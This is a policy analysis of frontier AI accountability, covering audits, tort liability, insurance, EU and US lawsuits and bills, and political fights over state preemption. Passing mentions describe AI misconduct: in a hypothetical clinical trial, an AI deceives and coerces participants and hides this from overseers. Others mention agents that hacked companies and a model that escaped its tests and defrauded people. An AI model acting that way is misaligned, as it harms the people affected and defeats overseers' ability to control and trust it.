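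Random assignment would need changes to work for AI. Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms that did roughly the same job. Frontier AI has a few specialist auditors that cannot replace one another, and a developer could easily stay on good terms with all of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A public body could appoint a lead auditor for about three years and let that auditor hire the specialists. Developers would object to an auditor they had not vetted, and they should be able to reject one on stated security grounds.

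Khan suggests that with so few laboratories, government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. But the government office has to be large enough to do the work. OpenAI proposed in June that CAISI evaluate models before release, with a deadline after which the developer could release them anyway. Khan observes that CAISI's small capacity would limit this check. Officials may also hesitate to publish bad news about a company their government sees as a national asset.

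With about five developers to cover, it would probably be best for a public body to assign and pay private auditors, and for government testers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' work. CAISI could do that with far fewer people than it would need to test every model itself. One experiment on Indian factories is limited evidence for a national system, but systems in which developers choose their own auditors have a worse record.

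### The shortage of auditors

All of these designs need people to do the audits. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues thought the field could probably audit every frontier developer at the lower assurance levels but not at the highest.

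Many of the people best qualified to audit have worked for a developer, and some still own shares in one. Most frontier developers were private companies when Brundage and colleagues wrote, so former employees could not easily sell their shares at short notice. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave too few auditors. The proposed compromise would bar audit leaders from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. Recent employees could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction during a cooling-off period.

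The ban on lead auditors owning shares in the companies they audit should start at once, since it affects few people and removes an obvious reason for distrust. Long cooling-off periods can wait until there are more auditors, because imposing them sooner may cause a shortage like the one Europe had with medical devices. Disclosure alone is weak protection, because a reader who learns that an auditor owns shares in the company still cannot tell whether that changed the findings.

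Universities are the most promising source of new auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. Some will later want jobs at the developers they audit, so they would need cooling-off rules too.

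## Liability rules and insurance

An audit can show that a developer has been careless, but it doesn't by itself make carelessness expensive. Liability law does this by making companies pay for harm they cause. Victims often wait years for the money, so the law changes conduct mainly by changing what companies expect. A developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to spend money preventing it.

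Without that expectation, developers and their customers get most of the benefits of a powerful model, while strangers bear much of the risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, should therefore be the main tool for governing frontier AI. Weil was responding to three researchers who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate.

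### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence. A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a $1 million filter would remove a 1 in 100 chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so a developer that leaves out the filter is negligent and must pay if the accident happens.

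In a product liability case, the victim has to prove a defect by showing that the maker built the product wrongly, designed it badly or failed to warn of a danger. The court looks at the product more than at the company's conduct, but the two overlap because many American courts ask whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost.

Under strict liability the victim only has to prove the harm and what caused it. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which can hurt people however careful everyone is.

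*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's law review article, explains why negligence suits advanced AI poorly. The victim must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not treat refraining from building the system as such a precaution. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice, still expose the public to a large risk, and owe nothing if the system causes harm. Under strict liability, the developer would also pay for harm that those practices fail to prevent, which would give it a financial reason to invent better safeguards.

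### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose a developer could pay at most $20 billion in damages, including its insurance. Releasing its new model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost other people $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Under strict liability, the developer would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $20 billion, so it expects to pay $20 million, or 2 percent of the expected harm.

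The developer is considering two safeguards, each costing $100 million. One halves the chance of the catastrophe. The other leaves the chance unchanged but cuts the loss to $100 billion, perhaps by letting engineers shut the model down sooner. The negligence figures rest on the assumption that a court would accept either safeguard as reasonable care.

| | Halving the chance | Cutting the loss to $100 billion |
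|---|---|---|
| Reduction in expected harm | $500 million | $900 million |
| Developer's expected saving under strict liability | $10 million | Nothing |
| Developer's expected saving under negligence | $20 million | $20 million |

Both safeguards are well worth $100 million to society, but the developer would buy neither. Under strict liability, the second saves the developer nothing because it goes bankrupt either way. Weil argued in Noema that once an award would bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

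In this example, negligence gives the developer more incentive to take care than strict liability, because a careful developer is not liable. That advantage disappears if courts cannot determine how much care was required. Either way, changing the rule does not solve the problem of a developer that cannot pay. Some frontier developers are worth far more than $20 billion on paper, but much of that value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe would probably destroy.

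### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main remedy is to charge developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, while they can still pay. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm.

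Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. But the system's deceit suggests that it could have done something much worse. If the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would also pay that $2 billion in punitive damages, with $20 million going to each participant.

The sum is right only if a near miss was certain to happen. In the earlier example, the expected harm was $1 billion. If one release in ten led to a near miss, a court would have to award $10 billion each time for the developer to expect to pay the full $1 billion. A developer with $20 billion to lose could pay that, but it could not pay the $100 billion award needed if only one release in a hundred led to a near miss. The scheme therefore works fully only if near misses follow at least one release in twenty,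 which makes them at least 50 times as likely as the catastrophe.

Weil concedes that the scheme fails where warnings are rare. In the discussion under the summary, he also accepts that developers might learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the large risk. He would therefore base the award partly on whether precautions against the small accident would also have helped prevent the catastrophe.

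Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, though a legislature could change that. Constitutional limits are harder to avoid. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be acceptable, and Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. In 2007, it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. But in 1993 it had upheld an award of 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Weil's proposal would depend heavily on the 1993 case.

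A jury would also have to put a number on a risk that experts cannot measure. Weil replies, correctly, that regulators have to estimate the same risk before anything has gone wrong. But a regulator can require a safeguard without knowing whether the risk is 0.2 percent or 0.02 percent, while for Weil's jury that difference would change the damages from $2 billion to $200 million.

### Compulsory insurance and a nuclear-style pool

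Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up the money, could not release the model. In the worked example, a $100 billion policy would raise the sum at stake from $20 billion to $120 billion. The insurer would have good reason to ask about the shutdown safeguard, and the requirement would work even if the developer's managers thought the risk was imaginary.

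The trouble with requiring insurance is that no company could cover a $1 trillion loss. Natural disasters cost insurers worldwide somewhat more than $100 billion in a typical recent year. If the law required more cover than anybody would sell, it would amount to a ban, and insurers would decide which models people may use. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role*, Weil accepts that a large enough catastrophe would exceed any plausible policy, and therefore wants punitive damages as well.

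The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 solved a similar problem for American nuclear plants. Each site's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to roughly $166 million per reactor. The Act limits the industry's liability to the total of these two layers, about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any loss beyond it.

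Weil objects to copying the nuclear liability system for AI because its cap would leave the public carrying the largest risks. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but have no equivalent set of rules for frontier models, so developers should bear the whole risk. He is right about the cap, but Congress could create a pool without one. Developers would share losses up to a set amount, and the company at fault would owe the rest.

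A pool would give developers a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. But the nuclear pool draws on more than 90 reactors, while frontier AI has roughly five developers. Each developer would have to promise more than $3 billion to match the nuclear total, and that total would still be less than 2 percent of the loss in the worked example.

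Even with these fixes, liability cannot address some harms. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, lists election interference, harms caused by foreign developers with no assets to seize, and harms caused by governments, which often cannot be sued and care more about politics than money.

### The EU's new product liability law

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence-type claims easier to win. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, required them to presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

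The EU passed a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to show that the maker was careless.

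Several provisions make that proof easier:

- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has made a plausible case.
- If the maker fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The victim still has to show that they are likely.

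A maker can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because nobody fully understands why models behave as they do. A developer could argue that no known test would have revealed a model's tendency to deceive.

The new directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination, so a woman whom hiring software rejected because of her sex would have to use other laws. The withdrawn directive would have helped her. The delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties also weakens the new directive, because until those duties begin in December 2027, a victim cannot rely on a breach of them to have a defect presumed.

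### American suits against OpenAI

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so courts are applying older state law case by case. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California Superior Court order from February, grouped their case with at least eight others.

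Most of these suits concern harm to the person using the chatbot. Two other sets of cases involve harm to someone else, which makes them closer to the questions frontier AI raises. In one, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Suits in state and federal court allege that ChatGPT contributed to both deaths. In April a federal judge let the federal suit go ahead without waiting for the state suit, but did not decide who was right (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

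The other set concerns a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information. A developer whose model had helped an amateur make a biological weapon would probably make a similar argument.

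State governments have begun to sue too. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They rely on consumer protection law and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how well it tests ChatGPT for safety. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also cite the AI agents that hacked other companies. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want courts to restrict work on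 self-improving models until someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users, and says it will work with states on industry-wide rules.

These suits could have a large effect without a verdict. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and change its platforms to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media. A court order on self-improving models seems much less likely, since judges would be using laws about honest advertising to set research policy.

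### Is a chatbot a product?

No American appeals court has settled whether a chatbot is a product, and lawyers disagree about what the best-known ruling decided. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that software is not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

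Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) interprets the ruling as treating the app as a product when the alleged defect is in its design, but not when it is in the ideas the app expresses. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, by another law firm and published on Mondaq, says the question remained open. The parties settled before trial, so no higher court resolved it.

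The distinction between design and ideas will be hard to apply to a model that gives dangerous instructions. The victim would argue that the developer designed too weak a filter, while the developer would argue that the complaint is really about information. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI has also described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", because product liability traditionally does not cover services.

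Victims can win even when a court decides that product liability law does not apply. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a California trial over social media addiction in which the judge held that the platforms were not products, but the plaintiff won on negligence. Other California courts have disagreed about whether platforms are products. A plaintiff who cannot use product law has to prove that the company was careless, which makes the company's records much more important.

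### Rival bills

Legislators and campaigners have proposed opposing answers to these questions. Three of the proposals below would give developers protection in exchange for something, and two would make developers easier to sue.

| Proposal | What it would do to liability | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Remove it for the very largest harms, unless the developer was reckless or meant to cause them | Publish and follow a safety protocol; publish a report on the model |
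| California SB 813 and Ball's proposal (2025) | Limit it for certified developers; Ball would remove it for harm from users' misuse | Volunteer for certification and meet a private body's standards |
| RISE Act (2025) | Remove it when professionals such as doctors use the AI | Publish details of the model and its instructions, and keep them current |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Make AI systems products under federal law, with a right to sue | Design with reasonable care and warn of dangers |
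| Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) | Impose strict liability for catastrophic harm | Pay, however careful it was |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), as introduced in February, would protect developers from negligence claims when a model enables a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acts without meaningful human control in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The protection applies only if 100 people are killed or seriously injured, or damage reaches $1 billion. A developer can also qualify through the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. The case for the bill is that liability does little to deter harms a company could never pay for, so a state loses little by giving it up in exchange for openness and outside testing.

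But the threshold is far too low for that argument. A developer with $20 billion can pay for a $1 billion accident, so liability works well in that case. It would also be strange if families could sue for negligence when a model helped to kill 99 people, but not when it helped to kill 100 and the developer's documents were in order. The developer would write the protocol itself, and the bill doesn't require anyone to check it.

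In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers who volunteer for yearly audits by a government-licensed private body be immune from liability when other people misuse their models. A developer would lose that protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball worked for Fathom, the non-profit that backed SB 813, a California bill based on the same exchange. After the bill stalled, Axios reported that Fathom planned a revised version for 2026 with a different kind of legal protection.

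Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, because a company selling a technology with so many uses would otherwise have to pay for every crime committed with it. He argues that almost any misuse of AI is foreseeable, since almost any human act relies on intelligence. Under tort liability, he argues, juries with no expertise would set the first standards, and lawyers would pursue whichever company had the most money. Ball adds that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. The immunity he proposes would not protect a developer whose model escaped from its tests and defrauded people, so it would probably not have covered the hacks of summer 2026.

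The comparison with telephones is fairly weak because a phone company cannot easily recognise a fraudulent call, whereas developers already run classifiers that screen for questions about weapons. Ball's safeguard against lenient certifiers is also hard to use. The government could revoke the licence of a certifier that did its job badly, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Because there are only about five frontier developers, officials might well hesitate to remove protection from two or three of them for one company's failure.

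The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, is narrower. According to VentureBeat (2025), developers would get immunity by publishing a model's training data, test results, known failures and full system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its behaviour). Doctors and lawyers would remain liable for how they used the model. This makes sense where a professional can catch the model's mistakes, and the disclosures would help them do so. But a patient could go uncompensated if neither the doctor nor the published documents gave any sign of the fault. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who tentatively endorsed the bill, warned that developers could accept liability to keep their secrets, redact too much, or take the 30 days allowed for updates when a crisis required faster action.

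Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, and would void contracts that waive those rights. Its great advantage is that Congress would settle whether AI is a product. Critics can fairly answer that calling AI a product does not define a safe design for the courts. A victim would still need costly experts to show that a better design existed, and the bill covers small developers as well as frontier ones.

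The last proposal, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or major disruption of infrastructure. Businesses that only use a model would be exempt. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by other people's modified versions.

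Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability largely because victims cannot prove negligence when design and safety choices are hidden inside a company. This is convincing, though a victim would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The bill's larger fault is that it imposes strict liability for the harms developers are least able to pay for, without requiring insurance. It would work well for a $2 billion accident, but the developer would still buy neither safeguard for the $1 trillion catastrophe in the worked example.

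Ball also argues that any liability rule becomes close to strict liability for models with published weights, because a developer could always have kept more control by not publishing them. Under the institute's bill, the few companies that publish frontier weights might stop doing so. The bill's supporters would consider this a benefit, but researchers who depend on such models would disagree.

### How courts use standards and audits

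Meeting a technical standard helps a developer in a negligence case, but a court can demand more. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Hand still found the owner at fault, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, frontier developers could not defend a weak test for biological risks just by showing that their rivals used it.

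Breaking a safety law usually counts heavily against a company, and in many states it settles whether the company was careless if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Following the law helps the company less, because courts generally treat the law as a minimum. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second model bill, would write this approach into law. Courts would consider how rigorous and independent a developer's tests were, but complying with a standard would not by itself defeat a claim. Ball's immunity, by contrast, would make certification close to a complete defence.

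Suppose a developer says its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, someone uses the model to make one, and the victims' families sue. The developer could show that it had met a published standard and passed an audit. If the auditor had only three weeks and a few documents to work with, the families' lawyers would point that out. They would also ask for the full report. If the auditor had recommended a stronger filter and the company had declined to install it, the report would become the families' best evidence, because it would prove the company knew of the danger. Florida already makes this kind of argument in its case against OpenAI. In its complaint, the state alleges that the company ignored repeated warnings from internal and external experts, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office.

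A developer that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to commission audits but also a reason to avoid written criticism. It may hire auditors through its lawyers and claim that their reports are confidential legal advice. The second model bill addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to keep test results and incident records for six years. If records were missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. Mandatory audits would also help, because a developer could no longer stay ignorant of problems by declining to be audited.

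### What insurers are doing

Many business policies don't mention AI, so insurers may already be covering AI accidents without charging for them. The industry has started drafting exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

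Other companies have begun to sell specialist cover for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, offers policies that pay when a system performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London back these policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a standard for AI agents and sells insurance to companies that pass an audit against it.

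In principle, insurers could enforce AI safety standards without any new law, but this would be harder for catastrophic risks than for common failures. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many insurers refused to sell cyber insurance to companies without basic protections such as a second login step, and companies adopted those protections. In the nineteenth century, Hartford Steam Boiler similarly inspected the boilers it insured. In both cases, insurers learned from frequent accidents which precautions worked. They could also learn from common AI failures, such as chatbots misquoting prices, because these lead to many claims. But they have no claims from a frontier AI catastrophe to learn from. One faulty model could also harm thousands of policyholders on the same day, and insurers depend on most of their customers not claiming at once.

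AI developers themselves appear to have little insurance cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. The previous month, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors, five times OpenAI's reported cover. Legislators who want compulsory insurance would probably have to start by requiring a few hundred million dollars of cover per developer, which the market might supply, and rely on a shared pool for losses above that.

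## How politics delays, weakens and redirects the rules

Legislators have drafted laws on audits, incident reports and compulsory insurance much faster than they have passed them. Many of the laws that pass are narrower than their first drafts, take effect later than first proposed, or depend on an office too small to apply them. The outcomes of the six cases below are on the public record, but the usual explanations for them are partly guesswork.

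| What happened to the rule | Case | What is documented | What people infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | California's SB 1047, 2024 | The legislature passed it and Governor Newsom vetoed it | Industry lobbying decided the veto, whatever reasons Newsom gave |
| Diluted | New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Amendments removed the ban on releasing very risky models and cut the top penalty from $30 million to $3 million | Governor Hochul wanted to protect companies |
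| Delayed | The EU's high-risk duties, 2026 | Lawmakers moved the start by 16 months for most systems | The date will slip again |
| Displaced by a weaker rule | Colorado's AI Act, 2026 | Legislators replaced it while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it in court | The lawsuit caused the change |
| Starved of staff | CAISI, 2026 | It had about $10 million a year and, in November, no permanent head | The administration wants it to stay weak |
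| Written by the regulated | California's SB 53, 2025 | Each developer writes the safety framework that the state enforces | Developers will keep their promises vague to avoid fines |

In American states, politics most often weakens the rules, probably more than it delays or redirects them. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that governors vetoed or derailed many of the broader bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for biased systems, and that legislators came back with narrower ones. The largest fight, though, has been over whether Washington should stop the states from regulating AI at all.

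### The failed moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate could pass the bill with a simple majority, but only if each clause concerned the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied its version of the ban to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

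Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it. Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws protecting children's safety and privacy. She and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some of those laws.

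The deal collapsed during an all-night session. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, had called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. Blackburn and Cantwell then jointly proposed removing the moratorium, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

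That count overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the clause once the deal had failed. Republican leaders tried again in December through the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea when they could not get enough votes. The president then acted without Congress.

### What the executive order has achieved

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In it, he argues that complying with many different state laws is hard, especially for start-ups, that some of these laws force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders.

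An executive order can direct federal officials but cannot cancel a state law. This order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force has existed since 9 January, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, and the Commerce Department had until 11 March to identify those laws.

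The administration first went to court over Colorado's 2024 AI law, which was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. The law required companies that make or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, arguing among other things that the law would force it to change its models' output to suit the state's views (National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026)). The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, and three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement.

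Colorado's attorney general had joined the other two parties in asking for the pause, so it was not a clear federal victory. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that their joint motion cited the chance that legislators would soon replace or amend the law. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public, and no judge ever decided whether the original was constitutional.

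xAI's lawsuit may have led Colorado's legislators to act sooner, but they might well have weakened the law anyway. Governor Polis had expressed doubts when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once. It isn't clear that the new task force was behind the Justice Department's decision to join the suit. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's statement did not mention the task force, and that the Commerce Department had missed its March deadline.

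The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took a different approach. On 1 July it asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed that law by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

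In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, this was mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to sue, and the judge did not discuss whether its free-speech argument was likely to succeed. xAI has appealed.

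At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still left open whether the task force or the FTC would get a court ruling before Congress passed a law. Neither the Colorado nor the Minnesota case concerns frontier safety. The complaint that states are regulating beyond their borders also looks weak, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers raise pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

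The order may still have worked by making legislators drop bills for fear of a lawsuit, which court records would not show. But Levy found that states were regulating more six months after the order, and Illinois passed its audit law the next month over the administration's objections.

### One national rule or many state ones

The best argument for a single national rule is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California demands a change to it, people in Ohio get the changed model too, though they never voted for California's legislators. The federal government also has the classified knowledge that some weapons tests require. Supporters add that start-ups cannot afford to follow 50 sets of definitions and deadlines.

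The point about start-ups holds for laws like Colorado's original one, which covered ordinary businesses that use AI in hiring. It hardly applies to the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, whose heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue and are nearly the same in all three states.

State laws are worth keeping mainly as a backup, because a state attorney general can still sue if an administration leaves a federal office empty or ignores its findings. Defenders of these laws also say that states can try out rules and Congress can copy the ones that work, but this is a weaker reason to keep them. Illinois's audits are a real experiment. Otherwise the frontier laws are too similar to teach much, and California keeps its incident reports confidential, which makes it harder to learn from them.

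Khan also argues that Congress can override state laws in a day, but a federal replacement needs tests, definitions and qualified auditors that may take years to develop. If preemption comes first, developers could spend those years under neither state nor federal rules. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until the federal rules are working, much as the European Commission wanted to tie its high-risk duties to finished standards.

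A federal "floor" would avoid much of the problem because it would displace only weaker state rules. The summary of the FRONTIER Act that Representative Trahan published in November calls for such a floor. Developers would still face the strictest state's law, however, and someone would have to decide which laws are weaker. For example, a state that required incident reports within 24 hours but no audits would be stricter than the federal bill in one respect and laxer in another.

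### Lobbying and election money

Companies have long lobbied on technology law. In 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying across all subjects, and OpenAI reported less than $2 million. In the 2026 elections, the AI industry also sought to influence voters directly by funding super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

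The AI super PACs belong to two networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and one national rulebook. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

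Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. More than a quarter of that was spent for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who helped write New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

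Leading the Future helped to defeat an author of a safety law, but the seat went to another supporter of regulation. The spending was plausibly meant to convince other legislators that writing such laws endangers their careers. It may have done so, but nobody has measured that effect. The networks grew cautious after the primaries, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount they spent on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, but Republicans did badly in general, so these losses are weak evidence about the effect of the money.

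Companies also back some safety laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. In a federal blueprint published in June, OpenAI praised the three state frontier laws and asked Congress to write their common duties into federal law and then preempt the states. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that fails its tests.

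### Who is capturing whom

Supporters and opponents of new rules both accuse the industry of regulatory capture, meaning that regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Sacks made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025, accusing it of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Campaigners for stricter law worry instead that companies will use their influence to get weak rules or none.

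Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture. Most worried about missing or weak regulation, and 15 described industry influence over which problems officials discuss. These are the opinions of a small group, so the study is more useful for understanding how capture might work than for estimating how common it is.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2014 book on the subject, argue that a critic has to show what rule would have served the public, that the actual rule moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Neither accusation fully meets this test. Anthropic's support for SB 53 would be an odd way to burden small rivals, because the law exempts them from its heavier duties. A start-up would face those duties only as it grew.

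The evidence for the other accusation is somewhat better. Khan read OpenAI's blueprint clause by clause and found that the developer would write its own framework and public report and decide what to redact. The yearly audit would check compliance with the framework, but nobody would check whether the report was complete. CAISI would develop its test methods with the companies it tests. Khan also notes that the blueprint defines safety narrowly, as protection from catastrophes, and leaves out fraud, discrimination and privacy, the subjects of much of the regulation that costs AI companies money.

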